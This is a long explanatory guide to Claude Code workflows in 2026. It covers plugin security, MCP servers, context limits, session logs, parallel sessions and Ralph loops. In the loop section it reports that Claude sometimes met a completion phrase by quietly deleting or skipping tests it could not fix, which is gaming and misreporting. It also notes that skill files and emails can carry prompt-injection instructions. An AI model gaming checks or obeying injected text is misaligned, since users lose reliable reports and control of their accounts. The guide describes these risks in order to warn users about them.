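Some people published their entire setup. In its October announcement, Anthropic pointed readers to Seth Hobson's collection of more than 80 subagents and to a marketplace by Dan Ávila with plugins for testing, documentation and project management. Such collections are useful to borrow from, but it rarely makes sense to install a whole one, because its author chose the parts for different projects. Han and colleagues also found that popular coding skills had almost no benefit on average.

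### What a plugin can do on the user's machine

A plugin can run code with the user's permissions, so it can read the same files, use the same saved passwords and send data to the same places as the user. People may overlook this because much of a typical plugin is ordinary text.

Permission prompts offer little protection here, because they don't cover a plugin's hooks or the automatic startup of its MCP servers once the plugin is enabled. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out that the user consents only once, at installation. After that, a skill can trigger a command, which can run a script that contacts an outside server, without the user approving each step.

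The text in a skill can also be harmful, because the model treats it as instructions. Red Hat considers this the hardest part to defend, since programs that scan code for dangerous operations can't tell whether an English sentence is a reasonable instruction. It advises having a person read skill files as carefully as code.

Even a useful plugin can require a lot of trust. Claude HUD used the login credentials that Claude Code stores on the machine to display the usage allowance, and it read the transcript, which can contain anything from the conversation. CallMe sent each call's conversation through several outside companies. Claude Code Docs had Claude read a third party's copy of the documentation, so whoever controlled the copy could change what Claude read. Nothing suggests that any of these developers misused this access. But users had to trust them and anyone who might gain control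 of their accounts, and three of the four projects were only days old when Mowshowitz listed them.

A stranger's project can carry similar risks without a plugin, because its settings can contain hooks and its `.mcp.json` file can list servers for Claude Code to start. Claude Code asks the user to trust the folder and approve the servers, but someone who has just downloaded an interesting project is likely to agree to both.

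### Anthropic's advice and later changes

Anthropic's basic advice has changed little. In February 2026 it told users in its directory to install plugins only from developers they trust and to review the contents first. Anthropic ran basic automated checks on submissions and reviewed those with an "Anthropic Verified" badge more closely, but acknowledged limits to what it could review. The April version of *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* adds that Anthropic doesn't control what plugins contain and can't verify that they work as intended.

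This is sound, but it doesn't help much with an unknown developer's week-old plugin, and a large number of stars is no evidence that anyone has checked the code. A user can check it by reading `hooks/hooks.json` and `.mcp.json`, which show what will run automatically, then the scripts they start, and then the skills. For a small plugin, this may take only a few minutes. Claude can help explain the code, preferably in a session where the plugin isn't active.

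Later releases addressed some of these problems. On 17 January 2026, Anthropic added a warning to plugin installation in its VS Code extension. Three days later, it let marketplaces pin a plugin to an exact commit. A pinned plugin stays the same until the marketplace's owner approves a different commit, so an attacker who takes over the plugin author's account can't immediately reach everyone who installs it. Red Hat's article from August still lists the lack of version pinning as a weakness. That was out of date, although pinning helps only where the marketplace uses it. By July, Anthropic ran a community marketplace that pinned every plugin and screened submissions automatically.

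Automatic updates involve a similar trade-off, since they would deliver a malicious change as quickly as a security fix. As of late 2026, they are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off by default for community and third-party ones.

Anthropic also made it harder to imitate its own plugins. Claude Code now accepts the official marketplace names only from Anthropic's repositories. The tool that checks plugins for errors rejects names that could pass for Anthropic's, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code will still install a plugin with such a name.

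Until a release in May 2026, two commands for inspecting MCP servers could approve and connect to the servers in another person's project without asking, if the user sent the output to another program. Since 6 November, Claude Code has also waited for the user to trust an additional folder before registering any marketplaces that the folder lists. Organisations can restrict which marketplaces employees use. By August, Anthropic also offered them a scan of uploaded skills and plugins that blocks those with malicious content and attaches a warning to those it can't fully verify.

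Since 9 November 2026, mods (the plugins that can add panels and buttons to Claude Code) have been able to use Claude's tools without a permission prompt, even where the user has set a rule to ask first. Deny rules still apply to mods.

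## Outside tools and the limited context window

By itself, Claude Code works with the files and programs on one computer. Much of what users wanted it to handle in January 2026 was elsewhere, in team chats, databases, inboxes and websites. They had three main ways to connect it:

| | MCP server | Command-line program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Claude uses it | Requests one of the server's tools | Runs a command | Reads pages, clicks and types |
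| What the user sets up | An entry in a configuration file, and often a login | The program, with a login if it needs one | An extension or a browser MCP server |
| What fills the context window | Tool descriptions, then results | The command and its output | Tool descriptions, then page contents |

### Slack, BigQuery and Sentry

Boris Cherny's setup used both MCP and command-line programs. Claude searched and posted in Slack, his team's chat service, through an MCP server. It ran `bq`, the command-line program for Google's BigQuery database service, to answer questions about usage data. It also fetched error logs from Sentry, which collects errors from running software, though Cherny didn't mention how it connected.

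His team keeps the Slack configuration in `.mcp.json`, a file stored with the project's code, so every colleague gets the same connection. An invented `.mcp.json` for the village hall project could connect Claude to the hall's calendar:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "hall-calendar": {
      "command": "uv",
      "args": ["run", "calendar_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

A request then goes like this:

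1. The user starts a session and approves the server. Claude Code runs `calendar_server.py`.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, such as `find_free_dates` and `cancel_booking`. Each comes with a description and the inputs it accepts, and Claude Code passes all of this to the model.
3. The user asks which Saturdays in May are free. The model requests `find_free_dates` with the right dates.
4. The server looks them up and returns the result, and the model writes the answer.

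Each operation is a separate tool, so permission rules can allow `find_free_dates` but require approval for `cancel_booking`. Since December 2025, a rule can also cover a whole server, in this case with `mcp__hall-calendar__*`.

A program like `bq` needs no server or tool list. The programmer Peter Steinberger, who mostly used OpenAI's Codex, argued for this approach in a post that Willison (2025) quoted in October. Steinberger only had to name the program. If the agent's first attempt failed, the program would print its help text, and the agent could work from that. GitHub's MCP server took up 23,000 tokens of context, down from almost 50,000 at launch. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, had nearly the same features and, in his words, "zero context tax".

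A command-line program's help text and output do take up some context, but only in sessions that use the program. A command can also filter its output, for example by picking ten relevant lines from a long log before the model receives it. The argument for command-line programs is weaker when the model doesn't already know the program, and some services have no good one. Permission rules are also cruder for command-line programs, because Claude Code has to recognise a risky command from its text.

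Users could write the programs themselves or have Claude write them. *Claude Codes #3* quotes the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who had built dozens of small scripts to send email, update his customer database and research startups. Tyler John had Claude Code call Google's Gemini through its command-line program to review Claude's work and spot things Claude had missed.

### Three ways to drive Chrome

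For a website with neither an MCP server nor a command-line program, Claude could use a browser. "Claude Codes" listed three ways to control Chrome: Anthropic's own extension, Chrome DevTools MCP and Playwright MCP. Mowshowitz preferred the extension, which he started by typing `claude --chrome`. Anthropic had released this feature as a beta on 17 December.

With the extension, Claude works in the user's own browser and can use any site where the user is logged in, without a separate access key. If it reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA, it pauses and lets the user handle it.

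The other two are MCP servers mainly for developers. Chrome DevTools MCP lets Claude inspect a page's error messages and network traffic, and Playwright is a tool for testing websites automatically. Both normally open a browser without the user's logins, which works for testing a site but is less useful for reading someone's email.

The developer Nader Dabit published ten workflows for the extension. Some were tests, such as clicking every link in a website preview and reporting the broken ones. Others automated office chores, such as collecting competitors' prices in a spreadsheet, or watching the user do a task once and repeating it fifty times. One told Claude to delete all promotional email from the last 24 hours.

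The last example shows the risk. Claude can do whatever the user could do on those sites, including things nobody can undo, and a hook that blocks `rm` doesn't stop it from clicking a Delete button. Prompt injection is also a danger. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, complained that Claude kept taking over his screen to test software, so he told it to set up a virtual machine and do its clicking there. This also reduces the risk, as long as the virtual machine doesn't have the user's logins.

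### Email, calendars and a folder of notes

The forecaster Peter Wildeford used Claude Code as an office assistant. He asked it to plan his day from his to-do list and calendars, find his most urgent emails, and list messages from the past two weeks that still needed a response. If someone wrote to suggest a meeting, Claude checked the calendar and drafted a reply. His setup instructions were simply to ask Claude.

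This can work, because Claude can write a script or configure an MCP server itself. But the user should still decide what access the connection has. Mowshowitz was letting Claude handle more and more of his email. He said he was somewhat afraid to let it act in his main account instead of only reading, but he thought the gains were worth it.

His distinction is useful because a bad summary of an email does little harm, while a bad reply can't be taken back. Wildeford's example falls in between, since Claude writes a draft that a person can check before sending. Even read-only access isn't completely safe, because anyone can send an email containing instructions for the model, and Claude may have another tool that lets it carry them out.

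Notes are easier to connect. The note-taking program Obsidian keeps them as ordinary text files in a folder called a vault, so the user can start Claude Code there. Mowshowitz had Claude manage his vault, and recommended Obsidian because it lets a person browse, search and edit the same files. He saw no mechanical advantage in using a plugin to run Claude Code inside Obsidian. He disagreed with a user who called the practice "vibe note taking", because he thought people should organise their notes deliberately, for themselves as well as for Claude.

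Files suit a limited context window because a note takes up no room until Claude opens it. Mowshowitz once asked for someone's contact details, and Claude found them in a stored certificate of insurance. He was sure he would not have found them there himself.

Large files can fill the context window if Claude has to read them in full, whereas a script can process a million rows and print a one-line result. Kaj Sotala, a writer and researcher, had Claude extract data from one spreadsheet file and write it into another. This worked well, but he decided that a language model was the wrong tool for the job and asked for a Python script to do it instead, which also worked.

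### What tool descriptions cost

Until mid-January, Claude Code loaded the description of every MCP tool at the start of each session, whether or not the session needed it. When Anthropic announced a fix on 14 January, its engineer Thariq wrote that a server could have more than 50 tools. Users had documented setups in which seven or more servers took up over 67,000 tokens.

Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, so these descriptions filled 33.5% of it before the user typed anything. If each pass through the loop adds 2,000 tokens, the remaining space has room for 66 passes, compared with 100 in an empty window. The last column below applies to the larger windows that came later.

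| Tool descriptions | Tokens | Share of 200,000 | Share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's server in October 2025 | 23,000 | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GitHub's server at launch | Almost 50,000 | 25% | 5% |
| Seven or more servers, January 2026 | Over 67,000 | 33.5% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's fix, tool search, works in four steps:

1. Claude Code measures the descriptions. If they take up no more than 10% of the window, or 20,000 tokens with Opus 4.5, it loads them all as before.
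2. If they take up more, it holds them back and gives the model a single search tool.
3. When the user asks for something that may need an outside service, such as posting in Slack, the model searches for a suitable tool. Claude Code loads the descriptions that match.
4. The model requests the tool in the usual way.

The seven servers used 67,000 tokens, or about 9,600 each on average, so a third server of that size would have triggered tool search. GitHub's server alone would have triggered it. On 16 January, Anthropic let users change the threshold. For example, `auto:5` lowers it to 5% of the context window.

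Willison was delighted. He had rarely used MCP because of this "context pollution", and now saw no reason not to connect dozens or even hundreds of servers. Mowshowitz agreed that it was now safe to connect many servers, including ones the user would rarely need.

They were right about the descriptions of idle tools. But a search takes an extra pass, and Claude first has to infer that a useful tool might exist. Skills have the same weakness. Thariq advised server developers to pay more attention to their servers' instructions, because Claude uses these to decide when to search. His announcement gave no figures for how often Claude found the right tool. A user who connected hundreds of servers would also have to trust that many programs.

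Tool search doesn't shorten the results that tools return, which can be longer than the tool descriptions. Anthropic had partly addressed this on 9 January, when Claude Code began saving very large results to disk and giving Claude a reference to the file. In March, Anthropic also limited each tool description to 2 KB, or roughly 500 tokens, though the descriptions for a server with 50 tools could still use about 25,000 tokens.

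### The dispute over compaction

Even a session with few tools eventually fills its context window, and the user doesn't choose what the compaction summary leaves out. Suppose the village hall developer mentions early on that one group pays a year in advance and must never receive a payment reminder. Two hours later, the summary might record that Claude is adding reminders but omit the exception. Claude would then continue the work without that instruction, and the developer would have no warning.

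Daniel San turned off automatic compaction for this reason and restarted his session whenever it reached the limit. A restart discards more than a summary does, but the user knows it has happened and decides what to tell Claude again. The user also has to be there to restart the session, so this approach is poorly suited to unattended work.

Many people replied that anyone who reached automatic compaction had managed their hooks, commands and subagents badly, which is only partly true. Someone with seven idle servers had lost a third of the window to them, and subagents can keep a lot of reading out of the main session (five of them used about 422,000 tokens in total when Willison had Claude document one project in October). But a difficult bug can involve dozens of files and several failed attempts, all of which matter to the next attempt, so good organisation only delays reaching the limit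 in such a session.

Mowshowitz advised "rescuing" important context into files when the window was getting full, which a display such as Claude HUD's makes easier to notice. This is probably the best of the three approaches, because the file survives both compaction and a restart, and the user can read and correct it. Someone still has to recognise what is important in time. Later in January, Mowshowitz wrote that he needed to get better at starting a fresh session for each issue.

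Anthropic adopted a similar method for plan mode that month. When the user accepted a plan, Claude Code cleared the context, so Claude began the work with the plan but without the research behind it. In February, Anthropic added an option to summarise only part of a conversation. San, his critics and Mowshowitz all argued from their own experience. A fair test would have to give Claude the same long task under each method.

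### What larger windows changed

On 13 March 2026, a one-million-token context window became the default for Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Users had previously paid extra for it. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has the same size window.

The context window is now five times as large as it was in January, so many tasks finish long before compaction. The 67,000 tokens of tool descriptions would fill only 6.7% of it, too little to trigger tool search under the January rule. A week after the March change, Anthropic hid plan mode's option to clear the context by default, though users could turn it back on. The larger window may have been the reason, though the release notes don't give one.

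Long conversations are still expensive, because Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model on every pass. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a temporary store, the prompt cache, and charges much less to reuse it. Fable 5.2's list price is $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. A 500,000-token conversation costs about 10 cents per pass while the cache lasts, and about $4 for the first pass after it expires. People on a subscription don't pay this directly, but long conversations use up their allowance faster.

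Several later features are meant to save this money. Since late March, Claude Code has suggested clearing the conversation when a user returns after 75 minutes or more. On 30 October, Anthropic added idle compaction to its VS Code extension and desktop app. When a user leaves a conversation of at least 200,000 tokens idle, Claude Code prepares a summary and uses it for the next message if the cache has expired.

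That threshold is the size of the entire window in January. San's objection applies here too, since someone who comes back from a long lunch may find Claude working from a summary even though the window was only a fifth full. So saving important decisions in a file is still worthwhile, even for people who never come close to the limit.

### Keeping session history

Compaction shortens what the model receives, but the full session log stays on the user's disk. The user can search the log for a lost detail, or have Claude do it, until Claude Code deletes the log, by default after 30 days. The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` controls how long logs are kept, and two widely read writers gave different advice about it.

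In October, Willison (2025) called the default "nasty" and set the value to 99999, which delays deletion for 274 years. He noted that users could not turn deletion off. In January 2026, Mowshowitz recommended 0 for the same purpose.

| Value | Effect in early 2026 | Effect in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Deletes logs after 30 days | The same |
| 99999 | Keeps logs for 274 years | The same |
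| 0 | Deletes existing logs and saves no new ones | Claude Code rejects it with an error |

Anthropic warned in its settings documentation from early 2026 that a value of 0 immediately deletes all sessions. When it began rejecting the value on 1 April, it explained in the release notes that 0 had "silently disabled transcript persistence", meaning that Claude Code stopped saving logs without telling the user. Neither source gives a start date for this behaviour, but nothing suggests that 0 ever preserved anything, and Willison's remark in October also suggests that it didn't.

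So Mowshowitz's advice was almost certainly already wrong when he gave it. Readers who followed it probably lost the history they were trying to keep. The mistake was easy to make because many programs use 0 to mean "no limit". It was also hard to notice, because Claude Code would have worked normally until the user tried to go back to an old session.

A user could have caught the problem in a minute by closing a session and trying to resume it. Asking Claude to look up the setting in the documentation first would probably have worked too. Much of the advice users shared that month was worth checking in a similar way, particularly when a mistake would only show up weeks later.

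Willison's value works as he intended, but keeping everything carries a security risk. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*, from mid-2026, describes users who lost design discussions and debugging notes to the 30-day default, with no warning and no way to recover them. Anthropic defended the default as a security measure, because logs can contain source code and passwords.

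The users deserved a warning, and Anthropic's concern is real. According to Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory*, the logs are unencrypted text, and if Claude reads a file of passwords, those passwords go into the log. A long retention period is reasonable on a well-protected personal computer, preferably with deny rules that keep Claude away from password files. On a machine that handles customers' data, even 30 days may be too long.

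## Running several sessions at once and for long periods

Each session has its own context window, so dividing work among several sessions keeps each conversation shorter. But most people in January 2026 ran several sessions more to save time. Claude often worked for several minutes without needing the user, who could start something else in the meantime.

### Cherny's numbered tabs

Boris Cherny ran five sessions in his terminal, in tabs numbered 1 to 5, and another five to ten in the web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's computers. He used system notifications to know when a session needed an answer. He often moved sessions from his machine to the web, and sometimes moved one back. A web session keeps running after the user closes the laptop, but it can't use programs and logins that exist only on that machine.

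Running fifteen sessions at once works only if they rarely need input. If each one stopped for input every half hour, Cherny would be interrupted every two minutes on average. His list of approved commands therefore matters more with fifteen sessions than with one.

Someone with fifteen sessions open may also finish fewer than fifteen changes a day. Cherny landed eight or nine pull requests a day over the thirty days he tallied in December. If he was already working this way, many sessions must have been used for questions, produced nothing useful or taken longer than a day.

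### Cantillon's eight folders

Molly Cantillon used eight instances of Claude Code to run much of her work and private life, each with its own folder: `nox`, `metrics`, `email`, `growth`, `trades`, `health`, `writing` and `personal`. Marginal Revolution's *The Molly Cantillon manifesto, A Personal Panopticon* (2026) reprints a long extract from her essay about what the instances did.

One ran on a schedule, compared usage data for her product with its code on GitHub, and told her what to build next. Claude also drafted a reply to every incoming email and recovered $2,000 she had been paying for forgotten subscriptions. Overnight it gathered data from her brokerage accounts, share purchases disclosed by members of Congress, betting odds and news, and it left a brief in the `trades` folder each morning.

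The instances worked separately and shared information through files. For example, the instance handling email could save a note about a customer's complaint, and the instance handling the product could read it on its next run. Like a subagent's assignment, such a note has to contain everything the other instance needs.

When a service had no API, Claude moved the mouse and typed. The command `caffeinate -i` kept one user's computer awake. When an instance finished, it texted her and continued after she replied. CallMe did much the same with phone calls.

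Separate folders are sensible because Claude Code keeps instructions and session history by folder, so the health instance doesn't start with trading notes in its context. But the folders don't restrict access, and an instance that can control the whole desktop can reach nearly everything its owner can.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the extract, thought it would probably be one of the most important essays of the year. Mowshowitz disagreed but recommended it as a source of ideas. He presumed that Claude had written it, and Roon, a widely followed poster on X, called it "egregiously recognizable claudeslop". Cantillon denied that Claude wrote it but, according to Mowshowitz, admitted that it would be surprising if Claude hadn't.

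The dispute is little help in judging whether the setup worked, because either Claude or Cantillon could have written an accurate or inaccurate account. The bigger problem is that her own description is almost the only evidence. For instance, she reports that Claude flagged a congressman's purchase of Netflix shares three weeks before the Warner Bros. deal, but she doesn't say how many other purchases it flagged or whether acting on this one would have made money.

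### Two branches in separate worktrees

Cantillon's instances mostly worked on different files. Programmers often want several sessions to change the same program, which causes trouble if the sessions share a folder.

In the village hall project, one session might add discounts while another fixes a bug in the invoices. The discount session runs the tests, gets a failure caused by the other session's half-finished edit, and starts repairing it. Its commit may also include the other session's changes. Git allows only one branch (a separate line of changes) to be open in a folder at a time, so a session that switches branches replaces the files the other is using.

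A git worktree is an additional working folder with its own branch and files, which shares the project's history. These commands create two:

```
git worktree add ../hall-discounts -b discounts
git worktree add ../hall-invoices -b fix-invoices
```

The user opens a terminal tab in each new folder and starts Claude there. Neither session's edits appear in the other's folder. When both have committed their work, the user returns to the main folder and combines the branches:

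```
git merge discounts
git merge fix-invoices
```

The two branches can still conflict when they are merged. If both sessions changed the same line of `booking.py`, git stops at the second merge, and the user or Claude has to decide what the line should be. If the discount session renamed a function and the invoice session added a call to it under the old name, git merges both branches without reporting a problem. The combined program then fails, even though each branch passed its own tests. Users should therefore run the tests again after each merge.

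Worktrees separate only files. If two sessions use the same test database, one can still delete a record the other needs. A new worktree also contains only the files that git tracks, so it lacks installed libraries and private settings such as passwords.

Claude Code has since automated much of this. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, from late 2026, `claude --worktree discounts` creates the folder and branch and starts Claude there. The `.worktreeinclude` file lists private files to copy. Claude Code also stops an isolated session from editing the main folder. The desktop app gives each new session a worktree automatically.

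### One cycle of the Ralph technique

Ralph is a way to keep a single job going for hours. The developer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps trying despite setbacks. It went viral in the last weeks of 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026).

The original is one line typed into a terminal, and shiqimei, in *Ralph Wiggum loop Claude Code*, gives a version for Claude Code. With the option for running without a user present, it looks like this:

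```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude -p; done
```

The line sends the text of `PROMPT.md` to Claude, waits for the session to end, and starts again. Suppose the village hall site has forty pages to convert to a new design. The prompt could tell Claude to take the first unfinished page in `PLAN.md`, convert it, run the tests, commit the change, tick the page off and stop. One cycle then goes like this:

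1. The loop starts a new session. Claude receives the prompt but nothing from earlier conversations.
2. Claude reads `PLAN.md`, finds twelve pages ticked off, and takes the thirteenth.
3. It converts the page, runs the tests and fixes what fails.
4. It commits the change, ticks off the page and stops.
5. The loop starts another session with the same prompt. The plan now has thirteen ticks, so Claude takes the fourteenth page.

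Each cycle starts a new conversation but keeps the code, the git history and the plan. This avoids what Geocodio (2026) calls "Claude amnesia", when compaction drops an agreed database design and Claude starts inventing another. Any lesson for later cycles has to be written to a file. Huntley compares this to putting up a sign by a playground slide after Ralph has fallen off it.

Anthropic packaged the technique as the `ralph-wiggum` plugin, which works differently. The user types a command such as this one:

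```
/ralph-loop "Convert every page" --max-iterations 20 --completion-promise "DONE"
```

*深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, osisdie's close reading of the script, explains that when Claude tries to stop, the Ralph Wiggum plugin's `Stop` hook searches the transcript for the agreed phrase. If the phrase isn't there, the hook sends the same prompt again. *The Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, a guide from January 2026, adds that a small file stores the prompt, the cycle limit and the number of cycles so far.

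All of this happens in one session, so the conversation keeps growing. Dex objected that this misses the main benefit of Ralph, which is splitting a job into small pieces with a fresh context window for each. He also found that the plugin failed with cryptic errors unless he turned off permission prompts, and that deleting its file while the loop was running broke Claude in that project until he disabled the plugin.

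### How the loop fails

The plugin checks only whether Claude has written the phrase. VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name* presents the plugin as the safe version of the technique and gives "All tests passed" as an example of a completion promise, but the hook doesn't run any tests. The phrase may also be true only because Claude quietly deleted or skipped the tests it couldn't fix, as Geocodio describes.

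An impossible task can keep Claude cycling, because the plugin's instructions forbid it to write the completion phrase falsely, even if it believes it is stuck. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a LessWrong post, objects to this on Claude's behalf and reports that Opus 4.5 called the wording a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty". Users also had a financial reason to object, because every cycle cost money and the plugin had no default limit on the number of cycles. Its documentation advised always setting one.

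A loop can also run for too long. Huntley calls this "overbaking", and Dex gives the example of a project where the loop added support for post-quantum cryptography, which nobody had asked for. Vague instructions cause problems from the start. Dex had one loop write the specifications for a personal productivity app and another build it, without reading either result. The app was poor, and when he then looked at the specifications, they were "way off base".

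Dex's most useful trial was a refactor, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. He spent half an hour with Claude drafting standards for his company's interface code and another half hour refining them with a more experienced colleague, then left Claude to apply them for six hours. The team liked the result but never merged it, because colleagues had changed the same files in the meantime. He now prefers to run one cycle each night and merge one small improvement each morning.

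The successes are harder to assess. The plugin's documentation mentions a $50,000 contract completed for $297 in model charges, but the $297 is only part of the cost because it leaves out the developer's time and any later repairs. VentureBeat also reports a 14-hour session that updated an old codebase to a newer version of React, a library for building interfaces. This is more believable as a typical use because the goal is clear and the result can be tested by running the program on the new version.

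*Ralph Loop*, Anthropic's page for the plugin under its later name, shows 196,527 installs, about four times the early February figure.

### Giving Claude a way to check its work

Cherny ended his thread by advising users to give Claude a way to verify its own work, which he considered probably the most important advice. He wrote that with that feedback, Claude will "2-3x the quality of the final result". He didn't define quality or report a comparison, so the figure is an estimate from his experience.

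The advice is well reasoned, because without a check Claude decides whether the work is finished using the same understanding that produced any mistakes. A failed test or browser error gives it information from outside the model to act on in the next pass. The check matters even more in a loop, where forty unattended cycles can build on an error made in the first.

For very long tasks, Cherny asked Claude to have a background agent verify the finished work, used a `Stop` hook to make the check more dependable, or ran the Ralph plugin. In late January, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly suggested giving Claude criteria for success instead of instructions and having it write the tests before the code, according to *Claude Code #4*, Mowshowitz's next post in the series.

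Cherny's advice should matter most where Claude has no way to check its work, such as on a web page it has never opened in a browser. Even there, a check helps only if it measures the right thing and Claude can't pass by weakening it. The ETH Zurich study of instruction files seems to be evidence against a gain as large as Cherny's, since removing the advice on testing saved money without significantly changing Codex's success, but the agents in that study could still run the projects' tests.

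In May 2026, Claude Code 2.1.139 added a built-in version of this, the `/goal` command, according to Inventive HQ's *Claude Code goal command guide*. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a folder pass and no test file changes. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a small model checks the conversation against the condition and classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. The Ralph plugin had no equivalent of the last verdict, which lets Claude stop working on an impossible task.

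However, the small model that evaluates the condition can't run commands or open files. If Claude skips three tests and reports that the tests pass, the model can't tell unless the conversation shows that. Anthropic therefore advises users to state in the condition how Claude should prove the result.

### Supervisors and swarms

Once several agents work on the same job, somebody has to divide it up and combine the results. Cherny and Cantillon did much of this themselves. Rohit Ghumare's guide to having agents do it, which *Claude Codes #3* summarised in January, compares these arrangements:

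| Arrangement | How it works | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | One agent assigns the tasks and checks the results | About three to eight agents, steps that must happen in order, a need for quality control | Slower |
| Hierarchy | Supervisors answer to a higher supervisor | Larger groups | Overhead grows, as in a human organisation |
| Peer-to-peer swarm | Agents communicate directly | Tasks that affect each other but have no fixed order | Messier |

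Ghumare warns that agents have to communicate, share information and keep out of each other's way, and that getting this wrong produces only "a more expensive failure mode". Large swarms are difficult because the number of possible lines of communication grows quickly. A supervisor with eight agents manages eight lines, but if all eight agents may need to talk to each other, they form 28 pairs. Each message also takes up room in the recipient's context window.

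Mowshowitz preferred supervisors for groups of agents, and a hierarchy if a group outgrew a single supervisor. He was willing to waste tokens on this because he thought they usually mattered less than a person's time or the quality of the result. That is reasonable when the extra agents improve the work, but they may only produce more for a person to review.

Huntley thought most people didn't need a group of agents. His *everything is a ralph loop*, from 17 January, compared such groups to microservices, a way of building software from many small programs that call each other. Microservices are complicated even when each part behaves predictably, and agents are unpredictable. Ralph instead uses one process in one repository and does one task per cycle. Huntley also recommended watching the loop and fixing the cause of each failure, a more hands-on approach than leaving it to run all night.

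Karpathy doubted agent swarms for another reason, calling the excitement about them "too much for right now" (quoted in a Hacker News thread by bigwheels, 2026). He said Claude now made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, rather than making simple syntax errors. It did this despite his attempts to prevent it in CLAUDE.md. He ran a few sessions on one side of his screen with a code editor open on the other, and advised people to watch closely any code they cared about.

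He still considered Claude Code a huge improvement and was enthusiastic about loops with a clear goal. His objection was about review. If a wrong assumption takes twenty minutes of careful reading to find, ten agents working quickly can produce more code than one person can check. Tests help less with wrong assumptions than with ordinary bugs, because Claude may build the same assumption into the tests.

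### What Claude Code has since built in

Karpathy was describing Opus 4.5, and the tools around it were changing quickly. A few days before his post, Anthropic had replaced Claude's temporary to-do list with tasks stored in files, which several sessions could share and which could depend on one another. In early February, it announced agent swarms together with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes the options as of late 2026, and most of them correspond to something users had put together themselves:

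| January method | Later built-in feature |
|---|---|
| Numbered tabs and notifications | Agent view, one screen for background sessions |
| Notes passed between folders | Messages between sessions |
| Ralph | `/goal` |
| A supervisor with several agents | Agent teams, or `/batch`, which splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents |
| A custom program that manages many agents | Dynamic workflows, in which a script runs the subagents and has them check each other's findings |

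Anthropic's *Agent view* shows sessions grouped by whether they need input, are working or have finished, so someone running ten sessions can find the one that needs an answer without checking every tab.

In an agent team, a lead session creates a shared list of tasks, and the other sessions claim tasks and message each other, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Claude Code uses file locking when a session claims a task, so two can't take the same one. It doesn't give team members separate worktrees, so the user or the lead has to assign each member different files.

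Anthropic warns that teams use far more tokens than a single session, and recommends one session or ordinary subagents for work that has to be done in order or in the same files. Teams were still experimental and off by default in late 2026. Their experimental status fits Karpathy's caution, but the technical problems Anthropic lists with resuming and shutting down teams may be enough to explain it.

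Loops caught on more than teams, at least with Cherny. By June he was saying that he no longer prompted Claude himself because loops did it for him. "My job is to write loops," he said. The programmer Armin Ronacher quotes him in *The Coming Loop* (2026) and gives a more mixed report. Loops had worked very well for Ronacher when translating a program into another language, and he also recommended them for research and for trying out ways to make code faster. He had little success with code he wanted to keep and understand. Each cycle tended to add a small safeguard against some local failure, which made the program look more robust but also made it harder to follow.

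## Running Claude Code locally through Claude Desktop

In January 2026, users could also run Claude Code in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Mac and Windows. It ran in a graphical window that Anthropic now calls the Code tab, so people who wanted several sessions didn't need a row of terminal tabs. Mowshowitz told readers they could use Claude Desktop for "local Claude Code", though only part of what happens is local.

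### What runs on the user's machine

In a local session, Claude Code reads files and runs commands on the user's own computer, but the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Each time Claude Code calls the model, it sends the conversation to those servers, including any code Claude has read. A local session therefore needs an internet connection.

In a cloud session, the project's files are on Anthropic's computers too, and commands run there. Anthropic launched this option on 20 October 2025 as *Claude Code on the web* (2025), and had renamed it "cloud sessions" by September 2026. The old name misled people, and Willison, a heavy user of the cloud version, disliked it because he always used the iPhone and Mac apps instead of the website. Two people using the same desktop app could be running Claude Code in different places, depending on what each chose when starting the session.

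Running the model at home as well requires a different model, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude for people to run themselves. Claude Code can work with other companies' models (Han and colleagues used it with Kimi K2.6), so someone with powerful enough hardware can connect it to an open model running on their own machine. This setup is separate from installing Claude Desktop.

| | Files and commands | Model |
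|---|---|---|
| Local session | The user's computer | Anthropic's servers, by default |
| Cloud session | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Code with an open model at home | The user's computer | The user's computer |

For most people the choice was between the first two. Willison preferred the cloud because a mistake there was much less likely to harm a computer he cared about. Brendan Long found both annoying. In *Claude Code is too cloudy*, from early 2026, he listed things the cloud environment couldn't do:

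- run Gradle, which he needed for building Android apps
- keep downloaded libraries from one session to the next
- build or run Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs
- install system software with `apt`
- use a graphics processor for machine learning

Running Claude Code locally avoided these limits, but Long then had to be at his computer and deal with permission prompts and sessions that interfered with each other. He had Claude write an app called Clawed Abode, which imitates the web version on the user's own machine. A small Python site like the village hall's would probably have run either locally or on the web.

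### Starting a session in January

Two sources describe the desktop version of the time, which was still a preview. skills.sh's *Claude Desktop Meta Skill*, dated 12 January, is an index to Anthropic's documentation. CometAPI's *How to use Claude Code on desktop*, written when Opus 4.5 was current, paraphrases the documentation in more detail. CometAPI sells access to models, and its article is shaky on the app itself. It tells readers to click "New Session" or an equivalent button, and it mixes in commands that install the terminal version. But it agrees with the index on the main points, and together they give roughly this procedure for the village hall project:

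1. The user installs the app and signs in. On first launch the app downloads its own copy of Claude Code.
2. The user selects the project's folder and chooses to run locally. Choosing a "remote environment" would start a cloud session.
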